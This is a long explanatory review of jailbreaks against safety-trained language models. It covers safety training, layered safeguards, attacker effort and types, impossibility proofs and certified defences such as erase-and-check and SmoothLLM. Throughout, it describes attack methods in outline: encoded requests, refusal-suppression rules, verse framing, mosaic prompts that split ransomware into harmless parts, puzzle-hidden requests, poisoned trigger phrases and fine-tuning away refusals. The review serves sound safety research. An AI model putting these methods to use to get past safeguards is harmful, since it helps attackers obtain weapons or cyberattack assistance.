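# Jailbreaks in safety-trained language models, and how safety certification should account for the effort attackers spend

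## Jailbreaks, safety training and elicitation effort

A jailbreak is an input written to make a language model do what its safeguards should prevent. Language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini learn to produce text from enormous collections of writing, which include material on weapons, poisons and breaking into computers. Developers therefore train the models to refuse certain requests and put further checks around them. A jailbreak presents a request in a way that gets past these safeguards. Researchers in Italy, for example, got past the safety controls of 31 AI systems by putting their requests into verse, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a reprint of a New York Times article. The word "jailbreak" first meant removing restrictions on mobile devices, particularly Apple's, according to the Greek newspaper Το Βήμα's *Ποιοι είναι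 οι AI jailbreakers* (2026).

The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, focuses on three harms that developers worry about most: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and AI systems that improve themselves or do AI research autonomously. Jailbreaks matter mainly for weapons and cyberattacks, where a person seeks help that the model should refuse to give.

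### What counts as a jailbreak

The US standards agency NIST (2025) classes a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack, meaning that the attacker is the system's main user and sends the hostile text personally. In prompt injection, as the term is used here, the user is innocent and the hostile text comes from someone else. For example, an office worker might ask an AI assistant to summarise the day's email, which includes an attacker's message with a hidden line telling the assistant to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies of AI services, also distinguishes jailbreak research, which assumes a malicious user, from prompt injection research, which assumes a malicious third party.

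In practice, the two terms overlap. NIST also has a category of "direct" prompt injection, in which the user's own text overrides the application designer's instructions, and journalists often list prompt injection as a way to jailbreak a chatbot. The two attacks share a cause. A language model receives its instructions and the material it should work on as one sequence of text, and nothing enforces the difference between them. But a model can resist one attack and not the other, so figures for prompt injection should not be used as figures for jailbreaks.

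Attackers can also get harmful output by fine-tuning a model, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. This can remove the model's habit of refusing, so the attacker may not need a clever prompt. NIST calls this fine-tuning circumvention. It requires control over the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), which an attacker gets either by downloading an open-weight model or by using a fine-tuning service that the developer offers. Noam Schwartz, chief executive of the AI security company Alice, told the New York Times that stripping an open model of its guardrails had been very complicated a year earlier but could now be done on a phone.

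A jailbreak does not change a model's weights. The company that hosts the model can respond with a new filter or a retrained version, but it can do neither for a copy that someone else runs with the safety training removed. Some attacks combine changed weights with a prompt. NIST points out that an attacker who slips poisoned examples into the training data can plant a phrase that later bypasses the model's safety training for anyone who types it.

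Most one-off jailbreaks are of little use to someone with a serious plan, because the plan raises many questions and each would need its own jailbreak. This is why there is interest in universal jailbreaks, which are reusable techniques that each work on most harmful requests in a domain. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his team's tests with most of the leading developers, Davies compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe that consistently yields harmful and accurate information, as opposed to a single toxic remark.

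Studies set different thresholds for what counts as "most" requests. The research nonprofit FAR.AI, in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), counts a technique as universal when it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Suppose an attacker's plan needs ten answers and the technique works 75% of the time. If every request succeeded or failed independently, the attacker would get all ten answers on the first try in about 6% of cases, and in about 85% of cases with three tries at each. Real failures are not independent, since a filter that blocks a request once will often block it again, so the higher figure overstates the attacker's chances. Even so, a success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts allowed.

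### How safety training teaches a model to refuse

Before safety training, a model has no particular tendency to refuse. Pre-training on internet text has taught it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and a likely continuation of a question about buying illegal firearms may well be an answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes this in three steps, which NIST describes based on the method OpenAI published for its InstructGPT model.

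1. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model trains to reproduce them. Where a prompt asks for something dangerous, the good answer is a refusal.
2. The model generates several answers to the same prompt and people mark which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score, r, that predicts those choices. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). A gap of two points corresponds to 88%. If raters reliably prefer refusals to instructions for making a poison, refusals of such requests come out with high scores.
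3. The language model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The third step usually includes a penalty for moving away from the model produced by the first step. For a prompt x and an answer y, the algorithm maximises the average of r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)], where r is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the model now gives to the answer, π₀ is the probability it gave after the first step, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model can drift towards strange text that the reward model happens to score highly.

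Safety training makes a model more likely to refuse prompts like the ones in the training set. It doesn't write a rule into the model or erase what the model learned in pre-training. The developer therefore relies on the training generalizing to prompts that nobody anticipated. It does so to a degree, and after thousands of examples a model refuses many forbidden requests that were not in its training set. The New York Times account calls the method only partly effective, and NIST describes attackers who try to recover the capabilities that safety training has suppressed.

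Constitutional training, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, keeps most of this process but changes the source of the judgements about harm. The developer writes a list of principles, called the constitution. In the first phase, the model drafts an answer to a harmful request, critiques the draft against one of the principles, and rewrites it; the developer then fine-tunes the model on the rewritten answers. In the second phase, the model produces pairs of answers, and an AI model uses the principles to pick the better one of each pair. These choices replace human ratings of harm in training the reward model, and reinforcement learning proceeds as before. The written principles are easier to inspect than the accumulated preferences of hundreds of raters, but the training still only changes how likely the model is to give a particular answer.

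Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have a confusingly similar name. Kumari, in *Explained*, describes them as separate filters that examine users' prompts and the model's responses. They leave the model itself unchanged. If a filter blocks a prompt in a test, the tester doesn't learn whether the model would have refused it.

### The layers of a deployed system

A person who uses a commercial chatbot deals with a model inside a larger system. Anthropic, in a post on the safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5, lists access controls, safety training, classifiers and offline monitoring. In a system that has all of them, a request meets them in this order:

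1. Account checks. The service establishes who is calling, limits how fast they can send requests, and may reserve some capabilities for customers it has verified.
2. The input filter. A classifier reads the prompt and can block it before the model answers. The developer chooses how strict to make it. For Fable 5, Anthropic set its cybersecurity classifiers to block a wide margin of probably harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through.
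3. The model, whose safety training should produce a refusal. Some developers also watch what happens inside it: OpenAI is developing classifiers that read the model's internal signals while a response forms and can interrupt it.
4. The output filter. A classifier reads the response and can withhold it or cut it off.
5. Later review. Automated tools or staff go through past exchanges, look for suspicious patterns, and can close an account.

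A harmful answer reaches the attacker only if the prompt comes from an admitted account and passes the input filter, the model answers it, and the answer passes the output filter. Later review cannot retract an answer already sent, but it can lead to the attacker losing the account, so it hinders a three-week project much more than a single question.

An Anthropic spokesperson told the New York Times, referring to layers of safeguards, that "bypassing one doesn't bypass the others". This is true only to the extent that the layers fail on different prompts. If the input filter, the model and the output filter each independently missed one dangerous request in ten, one in a thousand would get through. If all three missed the same requests, one in ten would get through, the same as with a single layer. A disguise that hides a request's meaning from one classifier may well hide it from another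 trained on similar examples.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer faces only the safeguards trained into the model, and they can remove those too. Safeguards also become less effective over time, for instance as new jailbreaks appear. The British government's AI Security Institute, which tests safeguards for developers, describes three kinds in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*: those that control access, those that control the system's behaviour, and maintenance safeguards, which keep the others effective.

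### Elicitation effort

Elicitation means getting a model to show a behaviour or capability. Safeguard red teams do it to find out how hard the model's protections are to bypass, and capability evaluators do it, usually with refusals removed, to find out what the model can do at its best. Elicitation effort is the expertise, time, queries, money and access this requires.

Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks distinguishes two kinds of expertise: skill with language models and knowledge of the field in which the attacker wants to do harm. A skilled prompt writer who knows no chemistry may extract a page of instructions and be unable to tell that one step is wrong. The scale therefore gives a jailbreak less weight when the attacker needs an expert to sort its good outputs from its bad ones.

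Time is the period from the first attempt to a technique that works, which can be minutes or months. Queries are the prompts the attacker sends during that period. On a monitored service, each query also adds risk, because it leaves a record that a later review may pick up. Attackers spend money on subscriptions, computing and staff, but the sum can be trivial. In 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania spent less than $50 to get harmful responses from six AI models.

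Access means what the attacker can see and change. An attacker with the least access has only a chat window that returns text. Some programming interfaces also return token probabilities or let the caller adjust how the model samples its words. An attacker with the most access has the model's weights. NIST notes that attack strings researchers optimise on an open-weight model sometimes also work on closed models, so access to one model can help an attacker jailbreak another.

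These five are partly interchangeable. In automated red teaming, one model writes candidate jailbreaks, the target responds, and a third model judges the result. The loop repeats without a person refining the prompts, so queries and computing replace skill. A single number such as "ten hours" or "$300" therefore describes the effort one method takes, and an attacker with different resources may find an easier method.

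Finding a jailbreak and using it also take different amounts of effort. A specialist may spend two months finding a technique that someone else can paste in two minutes. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that the Frontier Model Forum's draft rating system scores ease of discovery and ease of deployment separately. Easy reuse matters in practice only if the finder shares the technique. Some jailbreaks circulate freely online, but finders keep others secret so that developers will not fix the vulnerability.

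### Who the attackers are

No standard defines types of attacker, and the quantities below are only rough orders of magnitude.

| | Curious user | Skilled individual | Funded team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Little; copies what others post | Strong with language models, often no specialist in the harmful field | Specialists in both |
| Time | An evening | Weeks or months | Months, with several people at work |
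| Queries | Tens | Thousands, partly automated | Very many, across many accounts |
| Money | A subscription at most | Hundreds or thousands of dollars | A budget for staff and computing |
| Access | A consumer chatbot | Programming interfaces and open-weight models | The same, plus hardware to train its own attack models |

There are many curious users. Το Βήμα reports that 30,000 people took part within a year in HackAPrompt, a public contest in breaking AI models that several large AI companies helped to fund, and that David McCarthy of San Jose runs a group of almost 9,000 jailbreakers who trade techniques. The contest's winner, Valen Tagliabue, fits the second column. He spent much of 2025 working with Anthropic to probe the limits of Claude. The third column includes the Chinese state-sponsored hackers who used Claude to try to break into roughly 30 companies and government agencies.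 Anthropic discovered the operation by monitoring activity on its service.

The columns overlap, because a curious user can use a funded team's discovery once somebody posts it. They also differ between models. Matt Fredrikson, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who also runs the AI security company Gray Swan, told the New York Times that determined people can get past guardrails, "sometimes without significant effort". That is clearly true of some systems, but when FAR.AI ran the same basic search against four leading models in 2026, it found universal jailbreaks in only two. A better-equipped attacker might still break the other two.

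A claim that safeguards "work" means little unless it specifies the attacker. The AI Security Institute recommends that developers state which threat actors they have in mind, and on what assumptions, when they set out what their safeguards should achieve. The same information should be included in a safety certificate, meaning a statement by a party other than the developer that a named system met a named standard on stated tests.

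We need evidence on three questions. Can developers eliminate jailbreaks? If not, how much effort does one take today, by each of the five measures, and on which model? And what may a certificate claim about a system that still has some? Testing alone cannot settle the first question, because an untried attack might succeed however many others have failed, so mathematical proofs are also relevant.

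## What mathematical proofs say about eliminating jailbreaks

Several researchers have proved that some jailbreak will always exist, or that no filter can catch every jailbreak. Others have proved that a particular defence will hold against a particular kind of attack. Each proof makes assumptions about the model, the filter or the attacker, and it applies to a real system only to the extent that those assumptions are true of that system.

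Eliminating jailbreaks is easy if the system doesn't have to be useful. A chatbot that refuses every request has no jailbreaks, and neither does one that can only return answers from a pre-approved list of harmless ones. A proof that jailbreaks can't be eliminated must therefore assume somewhere that the system stays useful, or it would wrongly apply to these chatbots too.

### Guardrails and Gödel's theorem

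The broadest claim comes from Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (IEEE Security & Privacy, 2026), he argues that any finite set of guardrails has a prompt that defeats it. He counts almost any defense a developer might use as a guardrail, from cleaned training data to output filters and monitoring. The trade press reported the result just as broadly, for instance in Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*.

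The argument adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which showed that no finite set of consistent rules can prove every true statement of arithmetic. Vassilev works from a later version by Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the length of computer programs. A short program can print a million zeros, but most strings of a million digits have no such pattern, and any program that prints one has to be about as long as the string. Chaitin showed that any given proof system has a limit, some length n. The system cannot prove of any particular string that printing it takes a program longer than n, even though this is true of nearly all strings.

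To see why, suppose the system could prove that some string needs a program longer than n bits. Someone could then write a program that searches through all possible proofs until it finds one like this, and then prints the string. The program consists of a fixed part plus the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write down (30 bits for a billion). For large n, the program is much shorter than n bits, but it prints a string that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction.

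The preprint that Vassilev posted in 2025 contains the full proof, which applies this reasoning to prompts:

1. Take the set of prompts that a policy blocks. This set is infinite, because adding a harmless sentence to the longest blocked prompt gives a longer one that the policy should also block.
2. For a blocked prompt x, consider the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n". This is true of infinitely many blocked prompts.
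3. By Chaitin's argument, no checker can verify every true statement of this kind.
4. Therefore some adversarial prompts will evade any policy.

The fourth step doesn't follow from the third. The checker cannot verify how long a program must be to print x, but filtering doesn't require that information. A filter has to determine whether x is harmful, and by the first step the policy already blocks x. The chatbot that refuses everything is a counterexample. It also blocks an infinite set of prompts, so the first three steps apply to it unchanged, but no prompt jailbreaks it.

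Vassilev's second theorem, for real models that accept prompts only up to a maximum length, has a further problem. The search program must go through the blocked prompts, so it must contain the policy that blocks them. A prompt of a million tokens, at about four characters per token, is about 32 million bits long, and a program that prints a string never needs to be much longer than the string. A classifier with a billion parameters, at 16 bits each, takes up about 16 billion bits. If the guardrail is a classifier of that size, the search program is longer than any n for which the statement could be true, so there is no contradiction.

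The same paper contains a better argument that doesn't use Gödel. Human language is ambiguous, and a request to explain how people break the encryption that banks use might come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief. Any finite set of rules will probably misjudge some requests like this, and attackers can look for them. This argument is plausible and fits what has happened to safeguards so far, but it is an observation, not a theorem. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) uses Gödel more cautiously, describing the comparison as a historical analogy and disclaiming any derivation from his theorems. Vassilev may well be right that jailbreaks will persist, but his proof doesn't establish it.

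### A model as a mixture of behaviours

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, get closer to the question because their theorem is about what the model outputs. They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = a · P₋ + (1 − a) · P₊

P₋ is the ill-behaved source, P₊ is the well-behaved one, and a is the weight of the ill-behaved source before the model has read any prompt. (The paper writes α for a, and β for the quantity b below.) Safety training makes a small. If it leaves a above zero, a prompt can raise it again, because the model treats the prompt as evidence about which source is writing. After a prompt s, the odds in favour of the ill-behaved source are

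a / (1 − a) × P₋(s) / P₊(s).

Text that is much more likely to come from P₋ than from P₊ therefore makes the model continue as P₋ would.

In a simplified case, each sentence of such text multiplies the odds by eᵇ. Let b be 0.5, so that each sentence multiplies them by about 1.65, and let the starting weight a be one in a million. The odds are about 1 in 6,700 after ten sentences, about 1 in 45 after twenty, and slightly better than even after 28. In general, it takes about ln(1/a)/b sentences to reach even odds. If more safety training reduces a by another factor of a thousand, the attacker needs ln(1000)/0.5, or about 14, more sentences, which is an extra paragraph or two.

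The theorem itself asks for more than even odds. Wolf and colleagues score each sentence from −1 (very bad behaviour) to +1 (very good), and assume that the ill-behaved source averages γ or worse, where γ is some negative number. They prove that there is a prompt of length

(1/b) · (ln(1/a) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

after which the model's average score is below γ + ε. The first term is the one from the simplified case. The other two cover the distance from even odds to near certainty, and with ε = 0.01 and b = 0.5 they add 12 sentences. In the theorem, b is a lower bound on the average gain per sentence, so individual sentences can do better or worse.

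| Starting weight a | Sentences to even odds (b = 0.5) | Theorem's length (b = 0.5) | Theorem's length (b = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 14 | 26 | 3 |
| 1 in a million | 28 | 40 | 4 |
| 1 in a billion | 42 | 54 | 6 |

The last column is the more realistic one, at least for the models Wolf and colleagues tested. On Meta's Llama models, they estimated b at 5 to 20 and ln(1/a) at 18 to 30, which puts a between about 1 in 66 million and 1 in 10 trillion. Nobody can extract the ill-behaved source from a real model, so they used a copy fine-tuned to behave badly as a stand-in. When they fed its text to the safety-trained Llama 2 13B, that model began to behave badly after about three sentences, roughly as the theory predicts. A standard prompt telling the model to behave well delayed this by about one sentence.

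Two common defences do little better in the theory. Putting instructions to behave well in front of every conversation forces the attacker to lengthen the prompt in proportion to the length of the instructions. Generating several answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds only ln(number of answers)/b sentences to the prompt, which is again about 14 sentences for a thousand answers at b = 0.5. The model's own refusals during a conversation help somewhat, because each one is evidence for the well-behaved source, and the attacker has to write enough to outweigh them.

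The estimates also suggest that safety training has the side effect of raising b, which was about five times higher in the safety-trained model than in the same model before training. If training reduced a from one in a thousand to one in a million but raised b from 0.1 to 0.5, the number of sentences needed for even odds would fall from about 69 to 28. Wolf and colleagues leave this as a conjecture.

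How far this result applies to dangerous requests depends on two assumptions. The first is that a stays above zero, which is hard to dispute for a model trained on much of the internet. The second, more demanding assumption is that b stays above zero however long the prompt gets. If a model has learned to read a page of hateful text and then decline to continue it, the page is no longer good evidence that the ill-behaved source is writing, because the well-behaved source also responds to such pages, and so the odds stop rising. The theorem does not settle whether safety training can achieve this for most harmful text, which is an empirical question.

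The experiments also tested disagreeable and anti-immigration statements, not weapons instructions. The theorem concerns only the next sentence, and someone who wants a page of correct chemistry needs much more than one ill-behaved sentence. The theorem also covers only the model, and a separate input filter might easily detect forty sentences of ill-behaved text.

### What filters cannot decide

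There are also impossibility results for filters. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) consider filters that judge text by its meaning, beginning with computer code. Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour, such as acting as a virus. A perfect filter for malicious code is therefore impossible. As Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem assumes unlimited memory and doesn't strictly apply to real computers, but they point to virus detection as evidence that the problem is also hard in practice. Antivirus software is still useful, and the theorem gives no estimate of how many malicious programs a good filter would miss.

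The second result does hold for texts of limited length. Suppose a user asks the model to encode its answer and knows how to decode it. If the plain answer is impermissible, the encoded answer should be too, since it gives the user the same information. But the filter cannot determine which codes the user has, and for any harmless output, some code turns a harmful text of the same kind into that output. Therefore, either the filter blocks every output to be safe, or it can rule out none.

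The proof allows any code, including codes that no attacker could have. For example, only someone who already has a recipe for nerve gas could define a code that turns it into "Have a nice day". Glukhov and colleagues note that attackers usually have to choose a code without knowing the answer, which in practice means using a general method such as encryption. Encrypted output tends to look like gibberish, so a filter could block any text it can't decode, though this would inconvenience users with legitimate reasons for unusual formats. The model must also encode its answer without mistakes. Language models in 2023 often couldn't do this unaided, but a model that can run programs can.

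The third argument concerns harmful tasks split into harmless parts, which Glukhov and colleagues call mosaic prompts. Their example is ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Its individual functions have ordinary uses, and a user can request them in separate conversations and combine them. No filter that checks one exchange at a time can prevent this without also blocking the ordinary uses, because each answer is harmless on its own.

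This may be the most important of the three arguments in practice, because it would still hold if jailbreaks were eliminated. None of the individual prompts bypasses a safeguard, and a service can notice the pattern only by looking across many exchanges. The attacker must know how the parts fit together or get that from the model too, so the method requires more knowledge of the harmful field than a jailbreak that returns the finished product. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating this as a security problem, with access controls and user monitoring, rather than trying to build a better classifier.

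*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that run faster than the model they protect. Developers want fast filters because checking every message with a second full-sized model would be expensive, and someone would then have to check the second model.

Their main proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which anyone can create quickly but which take at least a set amount of computation to solve without inside knowledge. In the best-known version, the solver starts with a number, squares it t times, and keeps only the remainder after dividing by n, the product of two primes. If n = 77, t = 10 and the starting number is 2, the answer is 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can use a shortcut. The ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024, but with these primes the power 4 gives the same remainder, so two squarings are enough.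 When the primes and t are very large, the puzzle's creator, who knows the primes, can still get the answer almost at once, while everyone else has to do all the squarings one after another.

In the proof, an attacker locks a harmful request inside such a puzzle and hides it in the word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The filter doesn't have time to find and solve the puzzle, so it can't tell the prompt from innocent ones. Because the proof requires the filter to let innocent prompts through, it lets this one through too. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle, and then answers the request. The proof explicitly assumes usefulness, so it doesn't share the flaw in Vassilev's.

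However, the theorem only shows that some models exist for which no fast filter works. Ball and colleagues construct one by altering an ordinary model to check every prompt for hidden puzzles. They admit that this is contrived, but note that in 2016 attackers stole more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts that had also looked like a theoretical edge case. That is a good reason to take the theorem seriously, but it isn't evidence that a commercial model behaves this way. The theorem matters most when the model itself can't be trusted, for example because someone has tampered with its training. Ball and colleagues prove that if the model and the attacker share a secret key, even much slower and more powerful filters fail.

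Ball and colleagues also prove a result about output filters, but its assumption fits weapons instructions poorly. They assume that the harm in an output is hidden inside a puzzle, so that no efficient filter can recognise it. A filter can usually read instructions that a person can follow, and Ball and colleagues grant that output filtering is trivial where harm is easy to recognise. Their example of harm that is harder to recognise is a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain customers. They also prove that, when a filter rewrites prompts instead of rejecting them, a hidden request could survive any type of rewriting that a hidden watermark could survive.

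None of these filters has access to the model's weights or to its internal signals while it runs. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety has to be part of the model's own judgement. The theorems don't cover classifiers that read the model's internal signals.

### Guarantees against limited changes

Some proofs favour the defender by showing that a defence holds for every change to an input within a defined set. Computer scientists call such a defence certifiably robust. Here "certified" means mathematically proven, not approved by an auditor.

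*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents a procedure called erase-and-check, which can guarantee that certain attacks fail. Many automated attacks take a plain harmful request and add a string of tokens, often gibberish, that makes the model comply. Erase-and-check runs a filter on the full prompt and on versions with some of the tokens removed, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker adds 15 tokens to the end of a request, the version without the last 15 tokens is the original request. If the filter flags that version, the attack fails whatever the 15 tokens were.

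Erase-and-check is therefore guaranteed to catch at least as large a share of harmful requests with added text, up to the maximum length d, as the filter catches without it. The researchers could calculate this certified detection rate just by running the filter on harmful requests with no added text. The rate was 92% on 520 requests with Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% on 120 requests with a small classifier trained for the task. Without the erasing step, an attack needed only 12 added tokens to reduce the small classifier's detection rate to zero.

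The cost depends on where the attacker may put the extra text.

| Added text | Versions to check, for a prompt of n tokens | Example with 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One block at the end | d | 20 if d = 20 |
| One block anywhere | up to n × d | about 1,800 if d = 20 |
| Tokens scattered anywhere | grows as nᵈ | about 1.3 billion if d = 6 |

The small classifier took 0.3 seconds per prompt when Kumar and colleagues allowed for two scattered tokens, 4.6 seconds for four and 28 seconds for six. Each extra version checked also adds a chance of blocking a harmless prompt by mistake. The small classifier still passed at least 98% of harmless prompts, but Llama 2's accuracy fell as the number of versions grew.

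Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) use randomness instead in *SmoothLLM*. They noticed that changing about a tenth of the characters in the gibberish these attacks use usually stops it working. SmoothLLM makes N copies of the prompt, randomly changes a percentage of the characters in each, and collects the model's N answers. A judge decides which answers are harmful, and the system returns one that agrees with the majority verdict.

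The vote makes a fairly good defence much better. If each altered copy has an 80% chance of producing a harmless answer, ten copies give a harmless result about 99.4% of the time. If the chance is only 40%, the result is harmless 37% of the time, which is worse than using a single copy. The guarantee therefore depends on each copy having a high chance of producing a harmless answer. Robey and colleagues get a high chance by assuming that the attack stops working exactly when at least k characters of the added text have changed. Under that assumption, they can calculate the probability of a successful defence from k, the number of copies N, the percentage of changed characters and the lengths of the texts. The guarantee doesn't cover attacks for which the assumption is false.

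In tests with more than six copies, the defence cut the success rate of one automated attack, GCG, from 98% to below 1% on the open model Vicuna. However, it requires N times as many model runs and makes answers to ordinary questions somewhat worse. On a test of physical common sense, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 70.3% with 20 copies and 5% of characters changed. The defence also needs a reliable judge. Most other defences of this type need a second language model to judge answers or reword prompts. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* notes that this second model adds computation and that developers may have to defend it as well.

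Neither guarantee covers paraphrase. Erase-and-check can uncover the original request only if it is still there word for word. The Italian researchers who got past 31 systems wrote their requests as verse, and removing words from a poem doesn't produce a plain request that the filter would recognize. SmoothLLM relies on the attacker's added text failing when a few characters change, but a fluent request with some typing errors still means the same thing. Consistent with this, Robey and colleagues found that SmoothLLM only halved the success rate of PAIR, an attack that rewrites requests in ordinary language, on Vicuna and GPT-4.

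*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) proposes the obvious remedy, which is to vary the wording of the prompt instead of its characters. In experiments on three models and three attacks, this method balanced safety and usefulness better than earlier defences. But a guarantee against paraphrase needs an exact definition of the rewordings it covers. Counting added tokens or changed characters is easy, and researchers have certified text classifiers against swaps from a fixed list of synonyms. However, nobody can list all the ways of asking for the same dangerous thing, and deciding whether two requests mean the same thing is much of what the filter already has to do.

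### Existence and the cost of search

The main reply to the impossibility results is that a jailbreak can exist without anyone being able to find it. A message encrypted with a 128-bit key has a key that opens it, but an attacker who tried a trillion keys per second would need about five billion billion years on average to find it, so its existence is not a practical concern. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) explain in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* that cryptographers call a system secure if every efficient attacker has only a negligible advantage. By that standard, a model with jailbreaks could still be secure.

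The reply is incomplete, because cryptographers also have reasons to believe that the search is hard. They can often show that breaking a system would mean solving a mathematical problem that remains unsolved after decades of effort. No comparable argument exists for language models, and Villa and colleagues are still working on the definitions it would need. Safeguards for language models are at about the stage that they describe in the early days of modern cryptography, when people considered an algorithm secure until somebody broke it.

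The impossibility proofs differ in what they imply about how hard jailbreaks are to find. Wolf and colleagues prove that most sufficiently long texts from the ill-behaved source will work, so an attacker who can imitate that source well doesn't have to search for a rare prompt. In the construction by Ball and colleagues, harmful prompts are easy to produce, but only for a model built to accept them. Vassilev points out that his proof doesn't give attackers a method for finding jailbreaks, and that a prompt that defeats the old rules may fail against updated ones.

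He still thinks defence is worthwhile. In NIST's announcement of the paper, he recommends that red teams search constantly for new jailbreaks, that developers update their guardrails against each one, and that organisations prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. He wants to reach the point where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". That aim is sensible and doesn't depend on Gödel. Some systems were far from reaching it in 2025, when researchers got harmful responses from six models for less than $50.

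Developers currently cannot prove that a useful, open-ended chatbot has no jailbreaks, and nobody has proved that any particular commercial system must have one. It is sensible to assume that some remain, but the effort needed to find them has to be measured.

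## Laboratory experiments on why safety training leaves gaps

The impossibility proofs describe abstract models and filters. Experiments on real models can show where safety training stops working and how much a developer gains by training harder.

### Two proposed causes

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two causes, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

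Competing objectives arise because developers train one model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions, and refuse harmful requests. These goals rarely conflict in ordinary use, but an attacker can make them conflict by adding harmless-looking instructions about the wording of the answer that leave little room for a refusal. To refuse, the model must then disobey the kind of instructions it was trained to follow.

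Mismatched generalisation arises because pre-training covers far more material than safety training. For example, a model may have learned to read an obscure text encoding from internet data, while its safety training contained only requests in ordinary language. The model can then understand a harmful request in that encoding but has not been trained to refuse it.

Wei and colleagues tested these ideas on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, all models from 2023 that newer ones have replaced. They took 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red teaming and presented each in 30 ways, with the plain request as a control. They labelled the answers by hand and counted any on-topic answer as a success for the attacker, even if it was inaccurate.

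| How they presented the request | GPT-4 answered | Claude v1.3 answered |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 3% | 0% |
| With rules against the usual wording of a refusal | 25% | 16% |
| With the same rules reversed | 0% | 0% |
| In an encoding, with an encoded answer | 34% | 38% |
| With the best combination of methods for that model | 94% | 84% |
| At least one of 28 methods succeeded | 100% | 100% |

As a control, the reversed rules kept the prompt just as long and odd without setting instruction-following against refusal, and the attack stopped working. On a further 317 requests that the researchers had not seen while designing the attacks, at least one of the three best methods worked on 96% of them for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude.

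This is good evidence that the two ideas help people find jailbreaks, but weaker evidence that they correctly describe what happens inside the models, because the researchers couldn't inspect the models. They acknowledged that their confirmation was indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two causes a prominent hypothesis and says the reasons for these failures are not understood well enough.

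Wei and colleagues also predicted that larger models would not solve the problem and might worsen it, because a more capable model understands more kinds of disguised requests. In their tests, GPT-4 answered 34% of the encoded requests, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly failed to understand them, answered 3%. Later evidence broadly supports the prediction, since expert testers have found only a weak link between a model's capability and its resistance to jailbreaks. But FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for two of the four leading models it searched in 2026, so developers can make jailbreaks harder to find.

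Another prediction was that safety mechanisms would have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a weaker filter can't detect a disguised request that it can't interpret. Ball and colleagues' theorem about fast filters supports this in principle, though only for specially constructed models. The success of combined methods has also prompted further research, including *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026), which starts from the hypothesis that attack techniques a model resists individually can succeed together, because the combination falls outside what safety training covered.

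### The first few words of an answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, examined where in an answer safety training takes effect. They compared safety-trained versions of two open models, Llama 2 and Gemma (each with about seven billion parameters), with base versions that had only been pre-trained. They tested the models on 330 harmful instructions and used GPT-4 to judge the answers.

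The safety-trained Llama began its answer with one of two stock refusal phrases 96% of the time. The researchers then started the answers of the base models, which have had no safety training, with similar phrases. The most effective phrase reduced the share of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1% for the base Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for the base Gemma. A base model will therefore usually complete a refusal once someone starts it, so safety training could achieve nearly all its visible effect by changing only the opening words.

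To find out whether it does, Qi and colleagues measured how much the safety-trained and base models differed at each position in a harmful answer. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p(y) · ln[p(y) / q(y)],

where p(y) and q(y) are the probabilities that the safety-trained and base models give to the next token y. Suppose, to simplify, that there are only two possible openings, a refusal and an answer. If the base model refuses 10% of the time and the safety-trained model 99%, D is about 2.2. If both models have already read ten words of a harmful answer and both now continue it with 95% probability, D is zero. In both pairs of models, D was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

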